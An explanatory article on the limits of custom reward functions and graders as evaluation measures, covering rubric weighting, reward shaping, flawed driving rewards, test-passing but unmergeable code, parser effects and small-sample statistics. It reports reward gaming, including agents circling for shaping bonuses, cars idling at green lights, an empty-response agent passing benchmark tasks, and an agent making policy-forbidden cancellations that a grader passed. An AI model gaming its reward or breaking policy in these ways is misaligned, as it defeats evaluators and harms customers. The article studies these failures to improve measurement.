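# Scores from custom reward functions as evaluation measures: rater agreement, standardised graders and reuse of the training reward

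## How a reward function produces a scenario score

A reward function is a rule, program or model that assigns a number to an AI system's behaviour. Engineers usually write one for reinforcement learning, which adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Researchers can also write one to evaluate a system. They run the system through a small set of test situations, score its behaviour in each, and publish the average as evidence of how it behaves.

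Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that training rewards and evaluation metrics both take generated output and return a measure of its quality. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a service the company is now retiring, describes scoring functions that developers can use for both testing and training a model. But a function that is good enough to guide training may still be a poor basis for a public claim, and the standards for telling the difference are new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US standards institute, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation are only beginning to emerge.

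### From scenario to published claim

A scenario is one test situation: a prompt, a simulated conversation, or a task that the system carries out with tools. Customer service is a convenient example because companies write their rules down. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) describes the usual way to build a customer service test set. One policy document covers every scenario, and each scenario specifies what the customer wants, the starting contents of the company's database, and the behaviour that the policy requires.

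The system then acts, usually in conversation with a second language model that plays the customer. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of messages and tool calls, from the outcome, which is the state of the world at the end. The two can differ, for example when an assistant says it has booked a flight but the database holds no reservation.

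A human or automated rater examines the transcript, the outcome or both and assigns ratings. An automated rater is a grader, also called a "judge", "verifier" or "autograder" in the literature. If the rater gives several ratings, a formula weights and combines them into one score for the scenario. The scenario scores are then averaged over the whole set. Many teams set a pass mark for each scenario and report the share of scenarios that reach it. This pass rate can stay the same while the average rating rises, for example when a reply improves from terrible to nearly acceptable.

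In the last step, the researcher states what the score means. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test of chat assistants with simulated users, includes 132 customer-service cases, 71 of which require the assistant to approve or refuse a request by rule. The paper states that its claim covers only those 132 cases, not customer service in general. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators in its *Best Practice* guidance to write down why they are testing and exactly which ability or behaviour they mean to measure before they run anything, because that definition limits what they can later claim.

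### Three kinds of reward function

The oldest kind is a hand-written program. *τ-bench* (2024), a widely used set of airline and retail customer-service tasks, computes its reward as

r = r_action × r_output

where each factor is 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the one that correct handling would produce, and the second is 1 if the assistant's messages contain all the information the customer needed. Because the factors multiply, a single zero sinks the scenario. A program like this is cheap, gives the same answer every time, and anyone can read it. It also checks nothing that its writer left out. Some τ-bench customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the correct final database is then the untouched one. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tried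 an agent that returns empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, against 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. (The later τ³-bench fixes issues that people found in earlier versions, as Koren and colleagues note.)

Many qualities of a reply resist this sort of coding, politeness for one. A rubric handles them with a written list of criteria, which a language model applies to the reply. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the usual formula for a rubric with k criteria:

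r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

Here c is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the weight of that criterion. Dividing by the total weight puts the result between 0 and 1, so scores are comparable between a prompt with seven criteria and one with twenty. With a single criterion that a program can check, the formula reduces to the program-style reward.

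People set the weights by judgement. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, then set the weights for those labels by hand at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They also tried a version without numerical weights, in which the grader reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10. Models trained on that version did best overall, but nobody can inspect how the grader weighs the criteria. *RUBAS* (2026), a rubric reward for training agents to act safely, uses a language model to check whether the agent refused and programs for every other check. It also marks some criteria as non-negotiable. Breaking one brings a penalty for the whole group of criteria it belongs to, even if the agent did well otherwise.

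Rubrics written for testing can easily be reused for training. One demonstration in *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for rubric-based evaluation, uses the evaluation score directly as the training reward. It covers 402 prompts, each with about seven expert-written criteria.

A learned reward model dispenses with written criteria. People compare pairs of responses, and a model learns to give the higher number to the response they preferred. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B is

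P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

According to Gehrmann, rewards for text generation began as counts of word overlap with a reference text. Researchers introduced learning from human preferences in 2017 for games and robotics, and by 2020 had applied it to language in work on summarisation. Gunjal and colleagues list among its faults a tendency to rely on length, formatting quirks and the biases of the people who compared the responses. The formula uses only the difference between r(A) and r(B), so adding 5 to every score would leave every prediction unchanged. A score of 2.3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt.

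In *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the language model that plays the customer or friend also does the rating. After each reply, it updates two ratings from 0 to 100, one for how upset the simulated person is and one for how willing that person is to trust the assistant. A formula converts each final rating to a scale where −1 is a clear breakdown, 0 is the starting state and +1 is a realistic good ending, then averages the two. This average is both the benchmark result and the training reward. On scenarios where the assistant has to hold a boundary under pressure from the user, all 15 models compared averaged below zero, meaning that the simulated user ended up worse off on average than at the start.

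### What people use a score for

People use scores to compare two systems, to state how well one system performs, and to check whether it clears a threshold. One deployment shows all three uses. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) trained a support agent for a company's referral programme on a reward they designed. The reward combines the share of the agent's factual claims that its retrieved evidence supports with the agent's coverage of facts from human operators' replies. It deducts points when the agent breaks response rules or misses what the customer wanted.

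They then compared the agent with the old bot in an eight-day randomised test with real customers. The agent closed 80.8% of conversations without a human operator, and the old bot closed 63.3%. The company can use this difference to choose between the two, and it can use the 80.8% alone to see that operators still have to handle about one conversation in five. The team had also decided in advance that critical errors must occur in fewer than 5% of the segments that experts reviewed. The experts found them in 0.7% of 722 segments (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 1.6%), well below the limit.

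The same grader fault affects these uses differently. If a grader scores every system ten points too high, the gap between two systems is still correct, although both scores are wrong. A threshold verdict is still correct if the true score is far from the threshold, but may be wrong if it is close.

None of the live figures above is the training reward. The team judged the agent by closed conversations and expert review, and they had good reason to, because an offline score had ranked two versions in the wrong order. They had trained one version to match the templates that operators use for their answers. A grader that they had calibrated against human annotations preferred its answers in 74.2% of non-tied comparisons with the version they eventually deployed. In a trial with real customers, however, the template-matching version closed 78.6% of conversations and the deployed version closed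 84.4%.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far a score stays the same when someone replaces the scenarios, raters or runs with equally acceptable ones. Validity is how far the score supports the conclusion that someone draws from it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, illustrates the difference with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are consistent but wrong. The same thermometer can still be used to tell which of two rooms is warmer, because a score's validity depends on the conclusion drawn from it.

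Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, found a grader with the thermometer's problem, only worse. The study ran 2,160 customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and had a language model judge each one twice. The grader repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time. It agreed with the benchmark's database check on 56.2% of conversations, when a coin flip would agree with any set of verdicts about half the time. (Statistics such as kappa and alpha correct agreement for chance.)

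A database check can be wrong as well, so two people independently labelled 120 of the conversations. They confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a database change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation that did not qualify. The grader passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on the version, and giving it the policy document did not help. In the paper's leading example, the agent makes a forbidden cancellation, but the conversation ends smoothly and politely. A stronger model used as the grader still passed 6 of the 11. With the policy document it caught them all, but it also failed most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly. The original grader's verdicts were consistent between runs, so running it twice would not have revealed these errors.

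### Twenty refund requests

A small invented case makes these ideas easier to handle. A customer-service assistant meets 20 scenarios, and in each of them a customer wants a refund that the company's policy forbids. A grader marks four criteria as met or not met:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keeps to policy | 0.40 |
| Facts correct | 0.30 |
| Polite | 0.15 |
| Offers a next step | 0.15 |

The weights add up to 1, so the score is the sum of the weights of the criteria that the reply meets. A scenario passes at 0.75 or more. A reply that grants the refund can score at most 0.60, and a reply with a factual error at most 0.70, so both fail. A reply that is correct on policy and facts and offers a next step, but is rude, scores 0.85 and passes. To pass, the assistant must get policy and facts right and meet at least one of the other two criteria.

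Adding up points can also give the same reward to quite different patterns of success and failure, as Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) object in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. Here a friendly, constructive reply containing a false statement scores 0.70, and so does an accurate but curt refusal that offers the customer no next step. An empty reply might also get 0.70 if the grader treats it as breaking no policy and containing no errors.

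The test set is small but reasonable. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to a system tend to have large effects. Koren and colleagues regard requests that conflict with policy as a key part of testing such assistants, but they also want scenarios in which the customer is entitled to what they ask for. None of the 20 scenarios is of this kind, so an assistant that refused every refund could get full marks.

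The team runs the assistant through the scenarios, trains it, and runs it through the same scenarios again:

| | Pass after training | Fail after training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass before training | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Fail before training | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 16 | 4 | 20 |

The assistant's pass rate on 20 refund requests rose from 60% to 80%, a net gain of four scenarios. Six verdicts changed from fail to pass and two from pass to fail. Another 20 requests, or another grader on the same 20, might have produced a different split. If the training also used this rubric as its reward, the assistant was optimised for the same criteria used to test it. These possibilities limit what the team can conclude from the change.

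## What a reward function measures and what it misses

A reward function can be a poor evaluation measure even if nobody has trained a model on it, because training and evaluation have different requirements. Training requires the best behaviour to score highest, with enough partial credit for the system to learn from. Evaluators mostly see behaviour that falls short of the best, so they need scores that rank flawed attempts correctly, with gaps that reflect how much the attempts differ in quality.

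### Bonuses for progress

Many tasks give a reward only at the end, so a learner can try thousands of things without ever receiving one. Engineers therefore add bonuses for intermediate steps, which they call reward shaping. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a small example. A cyclist starts at the first of four positions in a row, with the goal just beyond the fourth. Each move loses 1 point, except the move into the goal, which earns 100. Riding straight there totals −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97.

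Now suppose the engineer adds 3 points for every forward move between positions. The straight ride totals 106, but a move forward and a move back earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so a cyclist who rides back and forth forever earns more than one who arrives. This happened in a 1998 experiment, quoted by Klassen, that rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal but did not punish it for cycling away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point.

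Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The engineer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), roughly how promising it is, and sets the bonus for moving from s to s′ at

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which shrinks later rewards (here it is 1, so nothing shrinks). With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions and 9 for the goal, a forward move gains 3 points and a backward move loses 3.

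| Route | No bonus | Bonus for forward moves only | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Back and forth ten times, then to the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |

The potential-based bonus adds 9 points to both routes, so the straight one still scores 20 points more. Each potential along the way is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only the difference between the end and the start. Ng and colleagues proved that bonuses of this form never change the best strategy. They also proved that no other kind of bonus is guaranteed to leave it unchanged unless the engineer knows more about the task.

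That guarantee is enough for training, but not for an evaluator who reports the total. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proved that such bonuses are guaranteed to preserve the order of two behaviours only when both start from the same conditions. A cyclist who starts one move from the goal scores 100 with or without the bonus. One who starts at the far end scores 97 without it and 106 with it, so the order flips. The total is even more misleading for unfinished attempts. A cyclist who gives up at the fourth position scores −3 without the bonus and +6 with it, which looks like a modest success.

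*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) shows that, for several common algorithms, a learner that receives potential-based shaping bonuses makes exactly the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potentials added to its value estimates. The bonuses guide the learner's choice of actions but contain no information about how well it performed.

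### Weights that let one fault offset another

The refund rubric has weights, though no bonuses of this kind. A reply that grants the refund against policy but is otherwise perfect scores 0.60, and one that follows policy but fails everything else scores 0.40. Both replies fail, so they count equally in the pass rate, but the one that grants the refund contributes more to the average score.

The same thing can happen to whole systems. Suppose assistant A grants the forbidden refund in 5 of the 20 scenarios and makes no other mistakes. Assistant B never grants the refund, and its only fault is that it is always rude.

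| | Average, original weights | Average, policy weighted 0.55 | Pass rate, original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 0.90 | 0.86 | 75% |
| Assistant B | 0.85 | 0.90 | 100% |

The middle column gives policy a weight of 0.55, facts 0.25, and politeness and next step 0.10 each. These weights are as reasonable as the original ones, but they reverse the result. Keeping to policy is certain to outweigh the other three criteria combined only if its weight exceeds one half.

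Arbitrary weights matter less in training than in evaluation, because a reply that meets all four criteria scores 1 whatever the weights are. The weights do affect scores below 1, which make up most of those in evaluation. They also limit comparison between organisations. Gehrmann argues that reward models built around one organisation's application and policies are not comparable with another's. Offsetting also affects rubrics that reward inclusion more than they punish error, since a long reply can regain the points it loses for mistakes by including more.

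A team can avoid some of this by multiplying the factors, as τ-bench does. It can also report policy breaches separately. A figure such as "granted 5 of 20 forbidden refunds" needs no weights, and a manager will probably find it more useful than a score of 0.90.

### Scores that bunch at the maximum

A yes-or-no criterion gives the same mark to a reply that barely meets it and one that meets it very well. Once most replies meet every criterion, most scores are at the maximum of 1. Two assistants might each get full marks in 19 scenarios and lose 0.15 for rudeness in the twentieth. Both would average 0.9925, even if customers found one far more helpful.

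A maximum score does little harm in training, where reaching it just means that the system has learned what it can from that reward. In evaluation, if two assistants both reach the maximum, an evaluator can't tell whether they are equally good or the rubric can't measure the difference. The maximum also limits measured improvement, since on a scale that ends at 1, a system that starts at 0.95 can gain at most 0.05 however much better it gets.

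### Driving rewards that rank a crash above a parked car

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the reward functions in 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to self-driving cars. They studied ten of the papers in detail and wrote to the researchers for any information the papers left out.

Their simplest check compares two imaginary drives, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Nobody would choose the crash, but seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation gave it the higher score. The points collected on the way outweighed the penalty for crashing, which is another example of offsetting.

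The remaining two functions failed a finer check, which finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. If p is the probability of a successful trip and G is the total score, the break-even point satisfies

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Muslimani and colleagues use a toy case in which success scores 10, parking 0 and a crash −50. The penalty looks stern, but p comes out at 50/60, so a car that crashes on one trip in six breaks even with a parked one. To put the break-even point at one crash in 100,000 trips, the crash would have to score −999,990. None of the nine published functions demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes. (One of the nine came from work on a racing game, where real road safety is the wrong standard.)

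Lenient penalties can be reasonable in training, because a beginner that crashes constantly will learn never to move if each crash subtracts a million points. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. But this argument applies only to learning, and is no reason to treat the resulting total as a measure of safe driving.

Thirteen of the 19 papers also used shaping, such as rewarding cars for staying near the centre of the lane or for not changing lanes. These are usually good habits, but a car that changes lanes to keep clear of an erratic pedestrian loses points.

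Some later work has moved away from this style. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found that cars trained on a popular summed reward sometimes waited at green lights. The cars received reward for standing still at a red light, and red phases were long, so they could collect more by missing the green. Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum with the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by penalty factors of at most 1. A collision ends the drive and subtracts one further point. A perfect drive is now the same under the reward and the benchmark's own metric. The new reward still fails the parked-car check, because a crash halfway scores about 50 − 1 = 49 points and a parked car scores none. They deliberately kept the penalty small so that the car would not learn to avoid driving.

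*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) also multiplies its factors, and gives −5 to any 3.2-second stretch of driving that contains a collision. Over a single stretch, crashing therefore scores lower than standing still, but a scrape and a fatal impact get the same score. Most of the quality factors cannot fall below 0.1, so bad driving still gets some reward for progress. This helps a policy learn during training, but makes a bad driver's score too high when the reward is used for evaluation.

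The older style is still in use. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds up four terms, including a penalty for drifting from the lane centre. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists, among the terms researchers use, a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which a parked car could keep earning.

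### Rewards tuned by trial and error

Eight driving teams told Knox and colleagues that they had adjusted their rewards by hand until training worked. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) examines the effects of this practice. In its survey of 24 experts, 92% had designed their latest reward function this way.

The test task is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent becomes thirsty at random and can eat only when it is not thirsty. The true goal is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

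Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions under different learning settings, and ranked the functions by how well the agents met the true goal. The rankings from different settings were almost uncorrelated, with Kendall's tau (1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones) between 0.04 and 0.12. A reward function that works in the settings its designer tried may therefore work poorly in others.

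They then gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, from four US research universities, an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. Sixteen (53%) submitted a function that failed to encode the task, meaning that for some placement of food and water, the strategy it rewarded most was not the intended one. The test for overfitting covered the 22 people who had tried several functions and submitted one that was valid at least in the easiest layouts. Fifteen of them (68%) had tried another function that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms.

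A reward function can rate single moments sensibly enough and still reward the wrong behaviour. One participant's function gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only, and 1 for being neither. Because rewards add up, the best strategy under these numbers is to stand at the water and drink forever, without eating. An evaluator who used the total as a score would give top marks to an agent that was hungry for the whole test. Most participants (83%) also rated single moments.

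The study was limited to a single toy task with a known true goal, and the participants had little time. Real tasks often have no agreed goal to check against, which makes such errors harder to find. Booth and colleagues also point out that researchers often use the tuned reward to measure success. If a team has adjusted the reward until its own method did well, scoring a rival method with that reward puts the rival at a disadvantage.

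Muslimani and colleagues responded with a check that needs no known goal. A person ranks some example behaviours, the reward function ranks the same ones, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares the two. Without ties it is

(pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

The driving example has four items to rank: success, parking, a crash, and a gamble with a 10% chance of crashing. These form six pairs. The reward function ranks the gamble above parking, and a cautious person ranks parking above the gamble. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. For the food-and-water task, eleven practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions. They picked the better one 65% of the time unaided and 93% when they could see the coefficient.

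In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners a harder task, tuning eight weights for a simulated moon lander. Agents trained with the resulting weights reached the landing pad in 63% of attempts when the designer had seen the coefficient, compared with 20% when the designer had not. One group had six people and the other five, so the size of that gap is very uncertain. Even with the coefficient, participants changed the weights 44 times on average.

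The same check would work for a refund rubric. Someone who knows the business ranks a dozen replies before seeing their scores, and the team looks for pairs that the rubric ranks in the opposite order. A dozen may be enough, since in the food-and-water task coefficients from 12 examples closely tracked those from 1,200.

### Code that passes the tests

Program-checked rewards can also miss faults that a human reviewer would find, although their pass-or-fail results seem to avoid the problems above. An August 2025 *Research Update* from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared test results with human review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' own tests in 38% of runs (95% confidence interval 19% to 57%). METR's staff reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand, and none was ready for the project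 to accept.

Four of those 15 had passed every test, but one of them got the core function wrong. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a test-passing solution acceptable, on tasks that had taken the original developers 1.3 hours on average. The sample is tiny, the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually high standards.

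METR's follow-up, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), addresses several of these weaknesses. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark that grades code by running tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each solution, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written ones.

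That 68% shows that human review is noisy too. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that 34% becomes 50%. Even after the correction, acceptance was about 24 percentage points below the test score, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. Unlike human contributors, the models had only one attempt and could not respond to comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may well differ for today's systems.

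Pass-or-fail tests also bunch scores at the maximum, because every solution that passes gets the same score of 1. Claude 4 Opus had 60 passing solutions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 63. According to METR, the progress between the two was mostly in code quality, which the tests could not measure.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests can also reject correct solutions, because developers write them to check one specific change and a correct solution may work differently. METR found valid solutions rejected on only one of 27 tasks, but those tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, which people had already screened for this fault. Home-made test sets usually haven't been screened for it.

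### The parser is part of the score

A program has to find the answer in a reply before it can check whether the answer is correct. The code that finds it is called the parser, and its design directly affects the score. A small experiment measured this effect on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. A very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, wrote 500 solutions with instructions to put the final answer between special tags. Three parsers then scored the same replies. A larger language model, which agreed with a person on 48 of 50 replies, judged 140 of the 500 (28%) correct.

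| What the parser accepts | Replies marked correct | Wrong replies accepted | Correct replies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right number anywhere in the reply | 192 (38%) | 57 | 5 |
| The right number as the last number | 133 (27%) | 5 | 12 |
| The right number between the tags | 46 (9%) | 2 | 96 |

The model's measured accuracy is 38%, 27% or 9%, depending on a few lines of parsing code. The loosest parser gives credit even when the right number appears in the working by accident. The strictest parser mainly measures whether the model followed the formatting instruction.

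Whether training seems to help can also depend on the parser. In one run that used the loosest parser for the reward, accuracy rose from 38% to 50% when measured with that parser and from 26% to 34% with the last-number parser. But the share of replies with proper tags fell from 39% to 6%, so the tag parser could have marked at most 6% of replies correct by the end.

The last-number parser was the most accurate of the three, but it was not the best training reward. When models always took their most probable next word, the one trained on this parser solved 32% of 50 test problems, compared with 46% for the untrained model. When they sampled words at random instead, the trained model did better. The ranking of the rewards could easily be due to chance, because each was tested in a single run with 100 training problems and a small model. The comparison of the parsers' accuracy is more reliable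 because all three scored the same 500 replies.

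## How uncertain a score from a few scenarios is

A scenario score would be uncertain even if the grader never made a mistake. A different set of 20 refund requests might have been easier or harder, and an assistant that handles a request well in one run may handle it badly in the next. With so few scenarios, these two sources of chance variation can produce a change as large as the refund team's rise from 60% to 80%. The choice of grader adds further error.

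### Intervals for a single pass rate

The standard error is the typical distance between the average from one sample of scenarios and the average that unlimited scenarios of the same kind would give. For n independent scenarios it is

SE = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the scenario scores. For a pass rate p, this becomes √(p(1 − p)/n). The team's 80% therefore has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/20) = 0.089, or about 9 points. Because n is under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many scenarios.

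The usual 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here 62% to 98%. If the method works, about 95 of every 100 intervals computed this way contain the true value. The method relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. Twenty pass-or-fail results are too few for that, especially when the pass rate is near 0 or 100%. For 19 passes out of 20, the interval runs from 85% to 105%. For 20 out of 20, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width. An assistant with a true pass rate of 95% gets a perfect score on 20 scenarios 36% of the time, and the interval then misses the true rate. Average ratings have the same problem. The assistant that was rude in every scenario but otherwise faultless scored 0.85 twenty times, so its standard error is also zero.

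Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often the usual 95% interval fails to contain the true pass rate. They drew 100 true pass rates at random between 0 and 1 and, for each one, simulated 200 test sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). Even with 100 items, the interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller sets. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results thousands of times to see how much the average moves, also did badly. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval stayed close to their stated coverage at all four sizes.

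The Wilson interval contains every true pass rate that would put the observed result within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that true rate instead of the observed one. With z = 1.96, its centre and half-width are

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

The centre lies slightly closer to 50% than the observed rate does, and the width never shrinks to zero.

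| Result | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 39% to 81% | 39% to 78% |
| 16 of 20 | 62% to 98% | 58% to 92% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |

The Bayesian method starts by treating every pass rate as equally likely, then updates on the results. After 16 passes and 4 failures, the probabilities follow a Beta(17, 5) distribution, whose middle 95% also runs from 58% to 92%. The same distribution gives the probability that the true pass rate is above a threshold. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, warn that a score alone cannot show whether a system has passed a threshold or is within the margin of error. If the refund team needed a true pass rate above 80%, its result of exactly 80% would mean a probability of about 41% that the system met the requirement.

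Later simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested the Wilson interval under harsher conditions, with many pass rates close to 0 or 100%. The usual interval contained the true rate 69% of the time with 15 items and 91% of the time with 100. The Wilson interval contained it 94.6% to 96.0% of the time on average at every size tested. Its coverage can be lower in individual cases, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found a minimum of 89%, at 11 items and a true rate of 95%.

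Opinions differ on how many results are needed before reporting an interval. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for as few as three runs of an agent, while Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15 items. Three passes out of three give a Wilson interval of 44% to 100%, which is valid but rules out very little.

These formulas are for pass rates. For average rubric scores, Arawjo recommends calculating the interval on a transformed scale so that it cannot extend beyond the rubric's lowest or highest possible score. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) instead extends the Bayesian method from two outcomes to several, each with its own weight.

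### Comparing the same scenarios before and after

The two Wilson intervals for the refund team, 39% to 78% before training and 58% to 92% after, overlap substantially. *Don't Pass@k* advises researchers to declare a difference only when intervals do not overlap. That rule is too strict for two versions tested on the same scenarios, because it ignores which scenarios changed. If six scenarios had gone from fail to pass and none the other way, the intervals would still overlap (39% to 78% and 70% to 97%), but chance alone would produce a result this one-sided only 3% of the time.

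The better approach is to look at the scenarios whose verdicts changed. The refund test had eight, six gains and two losses. If training had made no difference, each change would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The probability of at least six gains in eight changes would then be (28 + 8 + 1)/256, or 14.5%. Doubling it to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives p = 0.29. This calculation is the exact McNemar test, and the p-value is well above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

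A net gain of four scenarios out of 20 could not have met that limit, however the verdicts were split. Even four gains and no losses give p = 0.125. Arawjo prefers the mid-p test, which is less cautious because it counts only half the probability of the exact split observed. For the observed split, it gives p = 0.18.

A high p-value is not evidence that training did nothing. The Bonett–Price interval, which Arawjo recommends for paired pass rates, steadies the estimate by adding one imaginary gain and one imaginary loss. The interval for the true change runs from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 45. Bowyer and colleagues suggest calculating the probability that one system is better than the other. Their simpler method, which ignores the pairing, gives the trained assistant roughly a 90% chance of being better. The team has some reason to prefer the trained assistant, but not enough to claim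 a 20-point improvement.

### How many scenarios a 20-point gain needs

The number depends on how many verdicts change in each direction. If a share g of scenarios improve and a share l get worse, the number needed for an 80% chance of reaching p < 0.05 is approximately

n = (1.96√(g + l) + 0.84√(g + l − (g − l)²))² / (g − l)²

| Scenarios that improve | Scenarios that get worse | Scenarios needed |
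|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 37 |
| 30% | 10% | 76 |
| 40% | 20% | 115 |

The middle row matches the refund team's results. The exact test is a little stricter than this approximation, so 80 to 90 scenarios would be a sensible target. With 20, the exact test would detect a true gain of this kind about 17% of the time. To detect a 10-point gain, the team would need about 310 scenarios if 25% improved and 15% got worse.

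Pairing saves scenarios only if the two versions tend to pass and fail the same ones. The refund results show little sign of this. After training, the assistant passed 83% of the scenarios it had passed before and 75% of those it had failed. Using a separate set for each version would have required about 81 scenarios per set, barely more than the 76 in the table.

Real systems usually resemble each other more. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of the paired difference is about as large as that of a single model's score. For a system that passes 60% of 20 scenarios, this standard error is 11 percentage points, so a difference must exceed about 21 points to be significant.

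### Repeated runs and near-copies

An assistant that mishandles a request will often mishandle it again, so repeating a scenario adds little information about requests in general. If the same 20 scenarios are run five times and 80% of the 100 verdicts are passes, treating the verdicts as independent observations gives a Wilson interval of 71% to 87%, which is too narrow.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how little. They ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times each under two different prompts. For N problems with R runs each, the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) is

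variance = (B + W/R) / N

where B is the variance of the pass probability between problems and W is the average variance between runs of one problem. More runs reduce W/R, but B remains. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the intervals by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most.

The share of the variance that comes from differences between problems, ρ = B/(B + W), shows how many independent observations the runs are worth:

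effective number = N × R / (1 + (R − 1)ρ)

The median ρ in the study was 0.744. At that value, the refund team's 100 verdicts give about as much information as 25 independent ones. The interval is roughly 61% to 91%, which is not much narrower than the interval from a single run of each scenario. Zhou and colleagues found that treating all runs as independent made intervals about half as wide as they should be for predicting performance on new problems.

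The runs used a low randomness setting, and on about 80% of problems a model either passed all five runs or failed all five. A customer service conversation can have more turns and go in more directions, so its results may vary more between runs. If so, repeating scenarios would help more, though it still could not replace adding new ones.

Repeated runs can help a lot when comparing two similar systems on the same scenarios. A hard request is hard for both, so most of its difficulty cancels out in the difference, and much of the remaining noise comes from the runs. In Wang's example of a 164-question coding test, the smallest detectable paired difference is about 8 points with one run per question and between 2 and 4 points when many runs are averaged. Some of the refund team's eight changed verdicts may come from scenarios that the assistant passes about half the time with or without training,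 and several runs of each version would show which ones.

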